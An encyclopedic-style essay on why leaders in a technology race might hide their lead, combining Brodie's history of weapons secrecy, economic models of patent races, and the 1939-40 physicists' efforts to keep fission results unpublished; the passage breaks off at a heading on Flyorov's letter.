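# Hiding a technological lead to avoid provoking rival acceleration

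## What hiding a technological lead means

A country or company that leads its competitors in a technology has to decide how much of that lead to reveal. "Lead" here means the distance, in time or capability, between the front-runner and the next competitor. The front-runner can show its lead by publishing results, selling the product or testing the weapon openly. It can understate the lead by admitting that the advance exists but making it look smaller or later than it is. Or it can conceal the lead by trying to keep rivals from learning that the advance exists or how large it is.

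A leader may hide a technological lead because it fears what rivals will do if they learn they are behind. If they respond by hiring more engineers and spending more money, the lead shrinks even though nobody has stolen anything. The leader may also fear theft, the usual explanation for such silence, because a rival who gets the drawings can copy the device. The question has come up over atomic weapons, aircraft, supercomputers and, since 2022, AI models.

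Keeping new weapons secret is a fairly recent habit. *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953), by the American strategist Bernard Brodie, found that nineteenth-century governments hid troop movements in wartime but made little visible effort to hide technology. *Engineering*, a London weekly, printed cross-sections of new guns and reports of their trials, and the arms maker Krupp invited artillery experts from all the principal nations to its test range for steel guns. By 1906 this openness was fading. Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought* in secrecy, and critics in Parliament and the press objected that the example would encourage secrecy abroad, which would harm a country that wanted peace. Brodie thought that officials in his own day kept weapons secret with about as little thought as their predecessors had given to disclosing them.

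### How a rival may react

A rival that learns it is behind may work harder or spend more (the catch-up response), or it may cut its effort or give up because the race now looks lost (the discouragement response). Concealment guards against catch-up but also forgoes discouragement, so it benefits the leader only where catch-up is likely enough.

How a rival reacts to a revealed lead depends on the technology as well as on the rival. Brodie compared two hypothetical American announcements from the early Cold War. News of a bomber able to carry atomic bombs deep into the Soviet Union would have impressed Soviet leaders with American power. News of a revolutionary submarine would probably have had the reverse effect, because the Soviets could hope to copy it and had more use for submarines than the United States did.

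A lead can discourage a rival only if the rival knows about it. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), a theoretical paper on research races, starts from the observation that a company unable to see its competitor's breakthrough may fall behind without noticing, and so leave the race late. Secrecy therefore has a drawback for a leader that wants the field to itself, because the rival carries on with work it might have dropped.

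News of a success can also help a rival directly, by showing that the problem is easier than the rival had feared. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier two-stage model by Choi in which one firm's first-stage success always benefits its opponent for this reason. The result depends on the assumption, dropped in later models of patent races, that no firm can hide its success.

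A visible technological lead does not always provoke a rival to respond, as two examples from Brodie show. Prussia had adopted the breech-loading needle-gun by 1851 and used it in 1864 while fighting alongside the Austrians, who had every chance to study it. Austria did not adopt the gun and lost to Prussian troops armed with it at Sadowa two years later. Germany's naval secretary, Tirpitz, deliberately let other countries lead in submarines. He opposed buying them partly because he wanted richer states to pay for the experiments, and Germany had no submarines when six other powers had about two hundred between them.

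### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose two competitors race for a prize that goes entirely to the first to finish. Each has a constant chance of finishing per unit of time, an assumption that goes back to the economist Loury and that *Dynamic R&D Competition* treats as one of the standard ways to model such races. If the leader finishes at rate a and the rival at rate b, the leader wins with probability a/(a + b). Let the leader's rate be 0.5 a year, so it takes two years on average to finish. The rival's rate depends on what it knows.

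| Rival's state | Rival's rate per year | Rival's average time to finish | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the lead | 0.2 | 5 years | 71% |
| Alarmed | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 56% |
| Discouraged | 0.05 | 20 years | 91% |

If hiding works, the leader has a 71% chance of winning. If the leader shows its lead, its chance is 56% if the rival takes alarm and 91% if the rival loses heart. With p as the probability of alarm, the leader's overall chance from showing is 0.556p + 0.909(1 − p), which falls below 0.714 once p exceeds about 55%. At even odds the leader still does slightly better by showing (73%), so a merely plausible fear that the rival will catch up does not justify hiding the lead here.

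The threshold depends heavily on the rival. If discouragement would only slow the rival to 0.15, showing the lead gains little, and hiding it is better once the chance of alarm reaches about 26%. This lower threshold is probably closer to the military cases, because a state that fears for its survival mostly can't leave an arms race the way a firm can leave a market. If the rival is already working flat out, at 0.4 whether or not it knows about the lead, the leader gains nothing by hiding it.

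If a rival would react to a leak just as it would to an announcement, the risk of a leak reduces the gain from hiding a lead but doesn't change whether hiding is better than showing it. With a 50% risk of a leak, a leader who hides has an even chance of getting the hidden outcome or the same outcome as showing. This halves the gain from hiding and leaves the threshold at 55%.

This stops being true once hiding slows the leader's own progress. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a study of how US officials decide what to classify, points out that secrecy keeps useful results from a country's own scientists as well as from its adversaries. If secrecy slows the leader from 0.5 to 0.45, the threshold rises to about 61% with no leaks. It rises to about 67% with a 50% leak risk, because the leader is slowed whether or not the secret leaks and often gains nothing from hiding.

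It also stops being true if discovery alarms the rival more than an announcement would have. A rival may take concealment as a sign of hostile intent, or of a larger lead than the one it has found. If discovery always causes alarm, and the chance of discovery is 30%, hiding is the better choice only if an open announcement would have had at least about a 69% chance of causing alarm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that hold back for safety. In the model, a firm that detects its rival secretly racing starts to race too.

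### Five reasons for secrecy

Fear that rivals will try to catch up is only one reason to keep an advance quiet. Real cases are hard to judge largely because silence kept for other reasons looks similar.

Secrecy against theft protects know-how, designs or, in AI, the files that would let a rival run a copy of the model. It aims to preserve what the classification specialist Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, calls lead time. An adversary that has to repeat the work takes longer to build an equivalent weapon, and by then the originator has advanced further. According to an estimate cited in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, an American warhead meant for hardened targets cost about $10 million to develop, but an adversary that knew the successful approach could have developed it for about $2 million. Protecting that knowledge doesn't require hiding that the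 warhead exists.

Secrecy against alarm does require that. Here the leader hides the existence or size of the advance so that a rival has no reason to speed up. American officials have treated this as a reason in its own right. The US Department of Defense's *DoD 5200.1-H* (1999), a handbook for people writing classification rules, told them to consider whether knowledge of an achievement would "spur a foreign nation to accelerate its efforts to diminish our lead". Separate questions covered copying, surprise and countermeasures. The list had no question about whether the same knowledge might discourage a foreign nation, so an official who followed it would have weighed only one side of the gamble in the example above. (The handbook is now a historical document; the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is the current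 manual.)

A third worry is that the rival will counter the advance without matching it. The Allies learned about a German torpedo that homed in on the sound of a ship's propellers, and according to Quist they had countermeasures in place when Germany first fired it. Codebreaking is the clearest example, because a government that learns that others are reading its messages can change its codes, which is much easier than building a codebreaking service.

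Surprising an enemy is a separate aim from avoiding provoking rivals, although secrecy often helps with both. Surprise adds to a weapon's effect only the first time it is used. Brodie gives the example of chlorine gas in the First World War, a familiar industrial chemical in ordinary containers. It was extremely effective the first time, but armies then countered it quickly and easily.

Finally, a government or company may hide a program because the program breaks a law or treaty. In that case it fears sanctions, inspectors or prosecution, and would fear them even if it had no competitors. Executive Order 12356, an American rule on classification quoted in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, forbade officials to classify information to conceal violations of law.

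Several of these reasons usually operate together. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, the leaders of the wartime bomb program wanted secrecy to keep the Axis powers ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons and to make Germany less likely to accelerate its own work. They also wanted to prevent espionage and sabotage, and to use the weapon with maximum surprise. The history ranks surprise as the most militarily significant of these aims.

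### Hiding that something is possible, and hiding how

The reasons for hiding a lead differ in how much secrecy they need. A leader can hide that something is possible or how to do it, and the method often stays secret longer. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* adds an earlier stage, since even a government's interest in a field can alert an adversary to a promising line of research. The later stages are the fact that the technology works, the principle behind it and the details of making it. A panel of the US National Academies concluded in 1982 that the most important fact about a technology is "probably its very existence", because other governments that know it exists can start their own programs with confidence.

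Three decades earlier, Brodie had listed four reasons to hide a complex weapon: to avoid prompting the enemy to build its own, to avoid making that easier, to avoid revealing the strategic thinking behind the weapon, and to preserve surprise and delay countermeasures. Disclosing that the weapon exists undermines all of these to some extent except the second. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government knew that a bomb was possible and badly wanted one. From then on, in Brodie's view, American secrecy about the bomb could do little more than delay the first Soviet bomb and keep it less efficient than American bombs of the same date.

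Many scientists thought even that much was futile. In debates that the historian Wellerstein describes, they argued that atomic weapons rested on "facts of nature" that any nation with the resources could discover. Brodie accepted that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb, but answered that the timing could matter a great deal politically. This seems right, but it only justifies secrecy meant to prevent theft. Secrecy meant to avoid alarming rivals had lost most of its point once the bomb was public. The United States still hid its stockpile and its rate of production, and a leader in that position can understate the size of its lead.

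### Telling the reasons apart

The best evidence of motive is an internal document from the time of the decision in which the author names the reaction they feared. Memoirs and press statements are weaker evidence, because "we did not want to start a race" is a flattering way to explain a silence that may have had a commercial or legal cause.

Where no such document exists, the next best guide is exactly what the leader hid. When France adopted the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in 1869, officers from several European armies had already inspected the design in Brussels. The French still tried to hide that they were building it in quantity. Brodie infers that their secret was the plan to rely on the gun in the coming war with Prussia, which suggests that they wanted surprise and rules out a fear that the design would be stolen.

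The way a leader uses an advance can also reveal it. The US Navy's proximity fuze detonated a shell when it came near its target. For almost two years, the Navy fired shells with this fuze only at aircraft over the sea, where no enemy could recover them. The restriction makes sense if the Navy feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against Allied bombers.

Whom a leader hides a program from can also suggest why it is hiding it. A government that tells its allies about a program but hides it from its rival may fear theft, alarm or countermeasures. One that hides the program mainly from treaty inspectors probably fears exposure.

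The last clue is what the leader chose to show. If a state publicises an achievement but tightly controls the drawings, that is strong evidence that it did not fear alarming its rivals. States often have good reasons for publicity. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, finds that they may reveal a secret capability in a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a partial disclosure can provoke a competitor into spending on defences against something it only half understands. A state that does this wants its rival to respond wastefully. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more willing to signal a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary could counter it, so a decision to reveal may depend on expected countermeasures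 rather than on whether the state fears a race.

Four questions follow for any case in which a leader is supposed to have hidden its lead to avoid provoking a rival:

1. What did the leader hide, and from whom?
2. Was fear of a catch-up response the reason, or one of the reasons?
3. Did the secret hold, and for how long?
4. What did the rival do when it learned or suspected the truth?

Only the fourth question tests whether the leader's fear was justified, and the evidence on it is biased. Rivals react only if they uncover the secret, and they then react to the concealment as well as to the lead, so their alarm may overstate what an open announcement would have caused.

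## Patent races in which the leader can hide a breakthrough

Economists have studied the choice between showing and hiding a lead mainly through models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to finish takes the prize. In most of the early models, every firm could see its rivals' progress, so hiding was impossible. These models are still useful because a leader deciding whether to hide its progress has to guess how a rival would respond to seeing it, and the models predict that response.

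### Races in which everyone can see the score

In the models that Loury and others published around 1980, a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now. Past research has no effect, so no firm can pull ahead, and all of them compete hard until one succeeds. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), past research does matter. The paper's simplest race has two firms, and neither can work faster than the other. Each firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on the problem. The prize would repay the costs of one firm, but not of two firms that both carry on to the end.

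Under these conditions, any head start, even a day, makes the follower quit at once. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where it expected to break even with both still racing. From then on it would never leave, and the follower would have to drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower gains nothing by starting. It quits even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of winning might be almost as good as the leader's.

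Followers stay in the race if they can hope to become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways they can do so. If the research has two stages, a follower may get lucky in the first and jump ahead. A follower may also close the gap before the leader notices, because firms learn about each other's work only after a delay.

In their model of the delay, each firm advances zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period but not what it is doing now. Two firms that are level and near the finish both sprint, taking two steps per period. A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes sprints to catch up. A firm two steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes. A bigger prize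 leaves that gap unchanged, so a follower two steps behind still quits, but it makes a follower one step behind compete harder.

This race continues because the follower can keep its progress secret, which stops the leader from responding in time. The leader has no reason to hide its lead, because a rival that knows it is far behind gives up (the discouragement response).

Firms in these races can only choose among a few speeds. By contrast, in models published separately by Harris and Vickers and by Grossman and Shapiro in 1987, firms adjust their effort continuously as they work through a set number of stages. According to *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), one of the main results of these 1987 models was that firms work hardest when they are equally close to the finish.

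Kocourek solves a version with two firms and two breakthroughs. The first, an interim breakthrough, brings its owner closer to winning, and the second wins the patent. Greater effort makes the next breakthrough come sooner, and costs rise with the square of effort. If the firms don't discount future money, his equations give the efforts below, with the effort of two firms at the start of the race set to 100.

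| Firm's own progress | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 100 | 70 |
| One breakthrough | 106 | 186 |

A firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by 30% when its rival gets one. A firm that already has a breakthrough raises its effort by about 75% when its rival catches up. Announcing a breakthrough can therefore slow a rival or speed it up, depending on whether the rival is behind. If a leader announces its breakthrough to discourage a rival that has secretly caught up, the rival will increase its effort instead.

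These results depend on the race having a finishing line. Kocourek cites Hörner's 2004 model of a race that never ends, in which the leading firm earns income for as long as it stays ahead. Competition in that race is not necessarily fiercest when the firms are close. A long arms race probably resembles Hörner's model more than it resembles a race for a single patent, so the table is a poor guide to how a state would react.

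### When revealing a breakthrough pays

Kocourek then lets each firm see only its own breakthroughs, so each has to estimate how likely it is that its rival has had one. This estimate rises as the race goes on but levels off below certainty, because a rival that had its first breakthrough long ago would probably have won by now. A firm still waiting for its first breakthrough gradually reduces its effort, while a firm that has had one keeps increasing its effort. So even when a firm hides a breakthrough, its rival's effort changes, because the rival suspects a lead anyway.

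Suppose next that a firm can prove it has made a breakthrough without revealing how it did so. Kocourek's examples are Samsung's video of its folding phone and SpaceX's rocket launches. Offering proof discourages a rival that has no breakthrough, but it has two drawbacks. A rival that already has a breakthrough, or gets one later, works harder because it knows the race is close. The firm also never learns whether its rival has a breakthrough, because in this model a firm never reveals one once its rival has done so.

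Whether firms reveal a breakthrough depends on how hard the research is. Kocourek finds numerically that they reveal it immediately if the next one is likely to take a long time, because the rival will then stay behind and discouraged for a long time. If research is easy, firms never reveal, because each expects the other to catch up soon. If the difficulty is intermediate, each firm would like to reveal but prefers to wait to see whether the other does so first.

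In Kocourek's race, proof of a breakthrough contains nothing the rival can use. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004) drops that assumption. In his model, the follower knows that the leader has finished the first stage of research, but not how good the results are or whether the leader will pay to develop them. If the leader discloses its results, the follower can use them to improve its own. The follower also learns that the leader intends to continue, because a firm that meant to give up would not bother to publish.

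The follower continues only if its own first-stage result meets a threshold. Results range from 0 to 1, and a firm with result x can expect a final product worth (1 + x)/2. Development costs c. If both firms finish, competition leaves each with only a fraction α of its product's value. A firm that is sure its rival has given up should therefore continue if x is at least 2c − 1, while a firm that is sure its rival is going ahead should continue if x is at least 2c/α − 1. With c = 0.6 and α = 0.7, these thresholds are 0.20 and 0.71.

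Suppose the follower's result is 0.5 and it takes silence to mean a 50% chance that the leader has given up. Its threshold is then 0.41, so it continues. Suppose also that disclosure lets the follower close 60% of the gap between its own result and a better one.

- If the leader discloses a result of 0.75, the follower's own result rises to 0.65. It now knows that the leader is going ahead, so it needs 0.71, and it quits.
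- If the leader discloses a result of 0.95, the follower's result rises to 0.77. It stays in the race and has a better product than before.

The leader can't see the follower's result, so it has to choose the option with the best average payoff. With these numbers, it does best to abandon the project if its own result is below about 0.31, disclose the result if it is between about 0.31 and 0.92, and hide anything better. It hides its best results because they would help the rival most, so the purpose of secrecy here is to keep the rival from using the work rather than to avoid provoking it to speed up.

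The example assumes that the follower's interpretation of silence is fixed. In Gill's full solution, the follower works out why the leader might be silent, and this changes the result in some markets. If development is cheap and competition is mild, the follower will continue whatever it hears, so the leader says nothing. If competition is strong and costs are moderate, the follower assumes that a silent leader is going ahead, and many followers drop out for that reason alone. Disclosure would not strengthen the threat and might help the follower. If costs are high, disclosure always deters the follower.

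Strong competition poses a problem for the idea of hiding a lead to avoid provoking a rival. Silence can reassure a rival only if the rival takes it as a sign that nothing is happening, and a rival that expects a leader to be silent learns nothing from it.

Firms often announce products well before they can sell them. Gill cites a study of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, which found that 60% were announced at least six months before launch and 22% at least a year before. Management researchers have interpreted some of these announcements as attempts to scare off competitors, such as Netscape's early notice of its electronic publishing software, which experts saw as aimed at Microsoft. But an early announcement can also persuade customers to wait or investors to invest, so the figures are weak evidence of how often firms hope to discourage a rival.

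### Holding back to improve the invention

A firm may also keep a breakthrough secret because it is still improving it. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, model firms whose breakthroughs are private and grow in value with further work. A firm can patent at any time, which ends the race and shows its technology to future competitors. If it waits, its patent will be more valuable, but a rival with the same breakthrough may patent first.

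Fear of being beaten can make firms disclose too early. Using figures from the American seed-breeding industry in the late 1980s, Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that the best research period for society would have been 43% longer than the one firms chose. The inventions that firms patented were worth 62% as much to society as the ideal ones. Weaker patents would have recovered much of the loss, mainly because fewer firms would have entered the race and those that remained would have felt less pressure to hurry. The estimate depends on how fast a new seed variety gains value, which Hopenhayn and Squintani couldn't observe and inferred from research times and returns.

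In this model, firms do not stay silent to keep a rival calm. If a firm held back a discovery for two years and then rushed to release it when a competitor came close, a historian might mistake unfinished work for a strategy of concealment.

### Kim and Poggi's model of concealment

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) comes closest in this literature to the idea of hiding a lead because of how the rival would react. In its model, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each can develop the product with an old technology or first do research to find a new one. Kim and Poggi give the example of Covid-19 vaccines, which some companies developed with the established viral-vector method while others worked on messenger RNA. The new route is faster on average but needs two successes, first the discovery and then the product.

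Each firm has a fixed amount of resources to divide between the two routes. If it puts everything into the old technology it finishes at rate λL. If it puts everything into research it discovers the new technology at rate μ, and then finishes at rate λH. Everything turns on a threshold, λ\*:

λ\* = μ × λH × (1/λL − 1/μ − 1/λH)

The bracket is the average time that the new route saves. If running costs are negligible, the threshold is the competitor's speed at which both routes give the firm the same chance of winning. The firm should do research if its competitor is slower than this. If the competitor is faster, the firm should use the old technology, because it can win only by finishing quickly, and one lucky success can come sooner than two.

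If firms can see each other's discoveries and can't patent them, there are three possible outcomes. When λ\* is above λH, both firms do research even after one has found the new technology. When it is below λL, neither does research. When it is in between, both do research until one succeeds, and the other then goes back to the old technology, which Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy. This is the only outcome in which learning of a rival's discovery changes what a firm does.

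Suppose that a firm develops the product at a rate of 0.1 a year with the old technology and 0.5 with the new one, that research yields the new technology at a rate of 0.2 a year, and that costs are negligible. The old route takes ten years on average. The new route takes seven, with five for the discovery and two for the product. The threshold is 0.2 × 0.5 × (10 − 5 − 2) = 0.3. This lies between the rival's rates with the old technology (0.1) and the new one (0.5), so a firm that learns of its rival's discovery goes back to the old technology.

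Suppose the leader has found the new technology and its rival has not. If the rival knows this, it switches to the old technology, and the leader wins with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83.3%. If the rival doesn't know, it continues its research, and the leader has a 71.4% chance of winning before the rival finds the new technology. In the remaining 28.6% of cases, the rival finds it too, and each then has an even chance of winning.

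| What the rival does | Leader's chance of winning | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the discovery and falls back | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Stays unaware and continues research | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The uninformed rival knows that the leader may have the new technology, but it never puts the probability above 40%, because a leader that had made the discovery early would probably have won already. Even at 40%, the rival expects the leader to finish at a rate of 0.2 a year, below the threshold of 0.3, so research remains its best choice throughout the race.

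Hiding the discovery gains the leader only 2.4 percentage points here. With the other two rates unchanged, the gain shrinks to zero as the rate of discovery rises to 0.25 a year, where even an informed rival would keep doing research. It grows to about four points as the rate falls towards 0.17. Below that rate, an uninformed rival starts to hedge by shifting some resources to the old technology. A gain this small would not justify spending much on secrecy.

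Both firms in Kim and Poggi's model have the same resources throughout, so the rival can redirect its effort but not add to it. The leader hides its discovery so that the rival will waste time looking for something the leader already has, not because it fears the rival will spend more. Kim and Poggi name variable effort as a subject for later work. Suppose, going beyond their model, that an informed rival could also double its resources and put them all into the old technology. The leader's chance of winning would then fall from 83.3% to 71.4%, and hiding would raise that chance by 14 percentage points. This suggests that most of the case for hiding a lead depends on how much the rival can add.

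### Large prizes and prior-use rights

Kim and Poggi also let the leader patent its discovery and sell the rival a licence. Two firms using the fast technology will finish sooner and save on running costs. The leader can charge the rival the full difference between its prospects with a licence and without one. In the example, the rival's chance of winning is 50% with a licence and 16.7% without, so the fee is worth a third of the prize. Added to the leader's own 50% chance, that gives 83.3% of the prize, the same as it could expect if the rival knew of the discovery and had no licence. If the leader hides the discovery, it can expect 85.7%. Patenting reveals the discovery to the rival, which improves the rival's fallback when it bargains over the fee.

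If the leader hides its discovery, a rival may make the same discovery and patent it. Some countries have a prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using a technology it developed independently before someone else patented it. Without that defence, a leader that hides from a rival who would patent can expect only 76.2% of the prize, because it might have to pay for a licence to its own discovery. It does better to patent first. If the defence always works, hiding is safe and the leader's expected share returns to 85.7%.

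When costs are negligible, the example has an equilibrium in which firms patent and share the technology if the defence succeeds at most 75% of the time. If it succeeds more than about 89% of the time, both firms hide their discoveries. Between these values, neither outcome is stable, and Kim and Poggi expect firms to disclose some discoveries and hide others.

The money a licence saves doesn't grow with the prize, so a larger prize gives the leader more reason to hide its breakthrough. When running costs are large relative to the prize, finishing sooner is worth a lot, and the leader can collect part of the saving through the licence fee. When the prize is enormous, the saving is small by comparison and the leader cares only about its chance of winning. If the prior-use defence always works, the firms in the example patent and share when the prize is less than 58 years of one firm's running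 costs, and hide when it is more. Kim and Poggi note that a 2023 model by Chatterjee and colleagues also links large final rewards to hidden interim results, though it makes different assumptions about disclosure.

In this model, too high a reward for winning slows the race down, because firms stop sharing what they find and duplicate each other's work. This matters for policy because governments often raise the reward to speed up research.

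### Announcements that deter and announcements that provoke

*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the effect of an announcement. In its model, the leader may already have a new technology and a patent application for it. The patent office will publish the application after 18 months, but the leader can announce the application earlier without giving technical details. The follower must decide whether to pay for research into its own version.

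Once the leader announces a breakthrough, the follower can no longer hope to be the only firm with the technology. Its only gain from research would be avoiding a licence fee, so research becomes less attractive. But because the two firms work on similar problems, the leader's success is also a sign that the follower would succeed, which makes research more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on how closely success at one firm predicts success at the other.

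Angenendt and Ganglmair illustrate the model with a case in which research costs 0.33 and the follower initially believes there is a 50% chance that the leader has the technology. Their formulas give the following results if the follower learns nothing from silence.

| How closely success is linked (0 to 1) | Follower's expected gain from research after silence | Follower's expected gain after an announcement | Effect of the announcement |
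|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.23 | Follower drops its research |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.32 | None, because research never pays |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.36 | Follower starts research |

When the link is strong, the announcement makes the follower spend money it would otherwise have kept, because the news shows that the problem can be solved. The same mechanism operates in Choi's earlier model, but Kim and Poggi's model can't produce this full catch-up response. A leader that expects this response has good reason to stay quiet.

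When the link is weak, an announcement makes the follower give up its research, as in Kim and Poggi's example, but this time the leader benefits because of what the follower does next. Kim and Poggi's follower turns to another route that could still win it the whole prize. Angenendt and Ganglmair's follower has no such route and must buy a licence if the leader's patent is valid. To predict the effect of an announcement, a leader therefore needs to know what its rival would do instead, as well as what research it would abandon.

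Angenendt and Ganglmair tested the model against 1,797 press releases in which American firms announced pending patents between 2015 and 2021. They used the similarity of firms' product descriptions in annual reports as a proxy for how closely their research success is linked. Among 285 industries, those with more similar firms were significantly less likely to have any announcements (coefficient −6.3, standard error 2.4). This is consistent with firms keeping quiet where rivals could learn most from their success.

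The evidence is indirect because it covers what leaders did, not how their rivals reacted, and because similar products don't always come from similar research. Firms in the same industry may also keep quiet to protect current sales, an effect that Angenendt and Ganglmair include in the model. Announcements were more common in industries with many very small firms, which suggests some were meant for investors.

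### Where real races differ

All of these models assume that both sides know they are in a race, what the prize is and how difficult each route is likely to be. A real rival may not know that the technology is possible, or may not have thought of it. Angenendt and Ganglmair come closest to this, with a follower that learns from the leader's success, but even their follower knows what it is looking for. A rival that knows less can learn more from an announcement, so the models probably understate the alarm that the first news of a new technology could cause.

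In the models, secrecy also never fails and takes no resources. They leave out defections, resignations, photographs of test sites, and the chance that someone notices a group of scientists has stopped publishing. In Kim and Poggi's model, firms must patent a discovery immediately or not at all, so they can't hide it and reveal it later at a useful moment, as real leaders often plan to do.

Firms in these models also can't understate their progress. A firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough or say nothing, and Kocourek rules out any credible way to show that it hasn't made one. In practice, governments and companies can admit to a program but give a misleading date, or show an old version and withhold the new one. The models don't address whether a rival would believe them.

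States lack the enforceable patent law that shapes much of what firms do in these races. No court will enforce a patent on a weapon against a foreign government, and no prior-use defence protects a country that invented the weapon first. The leader therefore can't sell a licence, which is the main alternative to secrecy in Kim and Poggi's model. The follower also loses the reason it might have to give up its own research in Angenendt and Ganglmair's model, since a state that can't buy the technology has to develop it, steal it or go without.

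Second place is often worth having. The second country to build an atomic bomb gets a deterrent, and the second company to build a good AI model can still sell it. A rival that would benefit from finishing second has less reason to quit when it learns that it is behind, so the leader has less reason to reveal its lead to discourage that rival. In Gill's model, both firms can finish and sell, and the follower stays in the race whenever development is cheap enough.

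Finally, a firm in these models decides for itself how much to spend, whereas a weapons laboratory has to persuade a finance ministry and a research team has to persuade a board. Scientists may already suspect that a foreign rival is ahead, but news of the lead may still win them a budget they had been refused. None of the models separates researchers from their funders, although persuading funders may be the most common way a visible lead speeds up a rival.

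## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Between 1939 and 1949, scientists and governments tried three times to hide progress on the atomic bomb. In 1939 a group of physicists in New York tried to keep the first results on chain reactions out of print. The United States then built the bomb in secret, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested one without announcing it. Both governments have since opened many of their files, so historians can compare what each rival knew at a given date with what it did.

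### The physicists' ban on publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began to worry about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). His British colleagues thought that the physics wouldn't work and that secrecy was alien to science.

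The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made the danger more concrete. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if the split releases more neutrons, these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that if fission released neutrons, physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing. The letter warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous in the hands of "certain governments".

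Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the same idea with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume it would happen.

By mid-March both the French and the Columbia physicists had found the neutrons. The French published, while the Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* and then asked the journal to hold them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris with a plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

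Joliot refused to delay publication. He believed in open science, and he expected that if his team waited, someone else would publish first and the team might lose its funding for nuclear power. The request also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks the French would have found it more plausible from Fermi or Bohr. The French also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. An American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had made the French discovery first.

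On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

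The ban's supporters feared a German bomb. Weisskopf later said they had been "very much afraid of the Nazis", and Bohr wanted to keep the results from being used "in a catastrophic way in a war situation". They weren't protecting a lead, because no American program existed and the French were at least level with them. A published result could help German physicists and could also persuade German officials to fund the work. None of the letters and telegrams that Weart quotes distinguishes between these two dangers. But the first effect of publication in Germany was that physicists took a proposal to their government, which is the kind of response that hiding a lead is meant to prevent.

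### Self-censorship in 1940

Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe. The US government's uranium committee would not impose secrecy, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on how a reactor might work and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis.

The most valuable secret was Fermi and Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it suitable as a moderator, the material that a natural-uranium reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior administrator of the Columbia group, asked him to keep it secret. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves and wrongly concluded that it was too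 high. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough.

This secrecy was meant to prevent theft, since the Germans were already at work and the figure would have told them how to proceed. It may have been the most useful thing the physicists did, though Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The Germans might have distrusted an American figure that contradicted their own, or found their mistake later.

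In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay publication, but on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission.

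Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical Review* later printed many of them, including those on the discovery of plutonium.

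### Flyorov's letter

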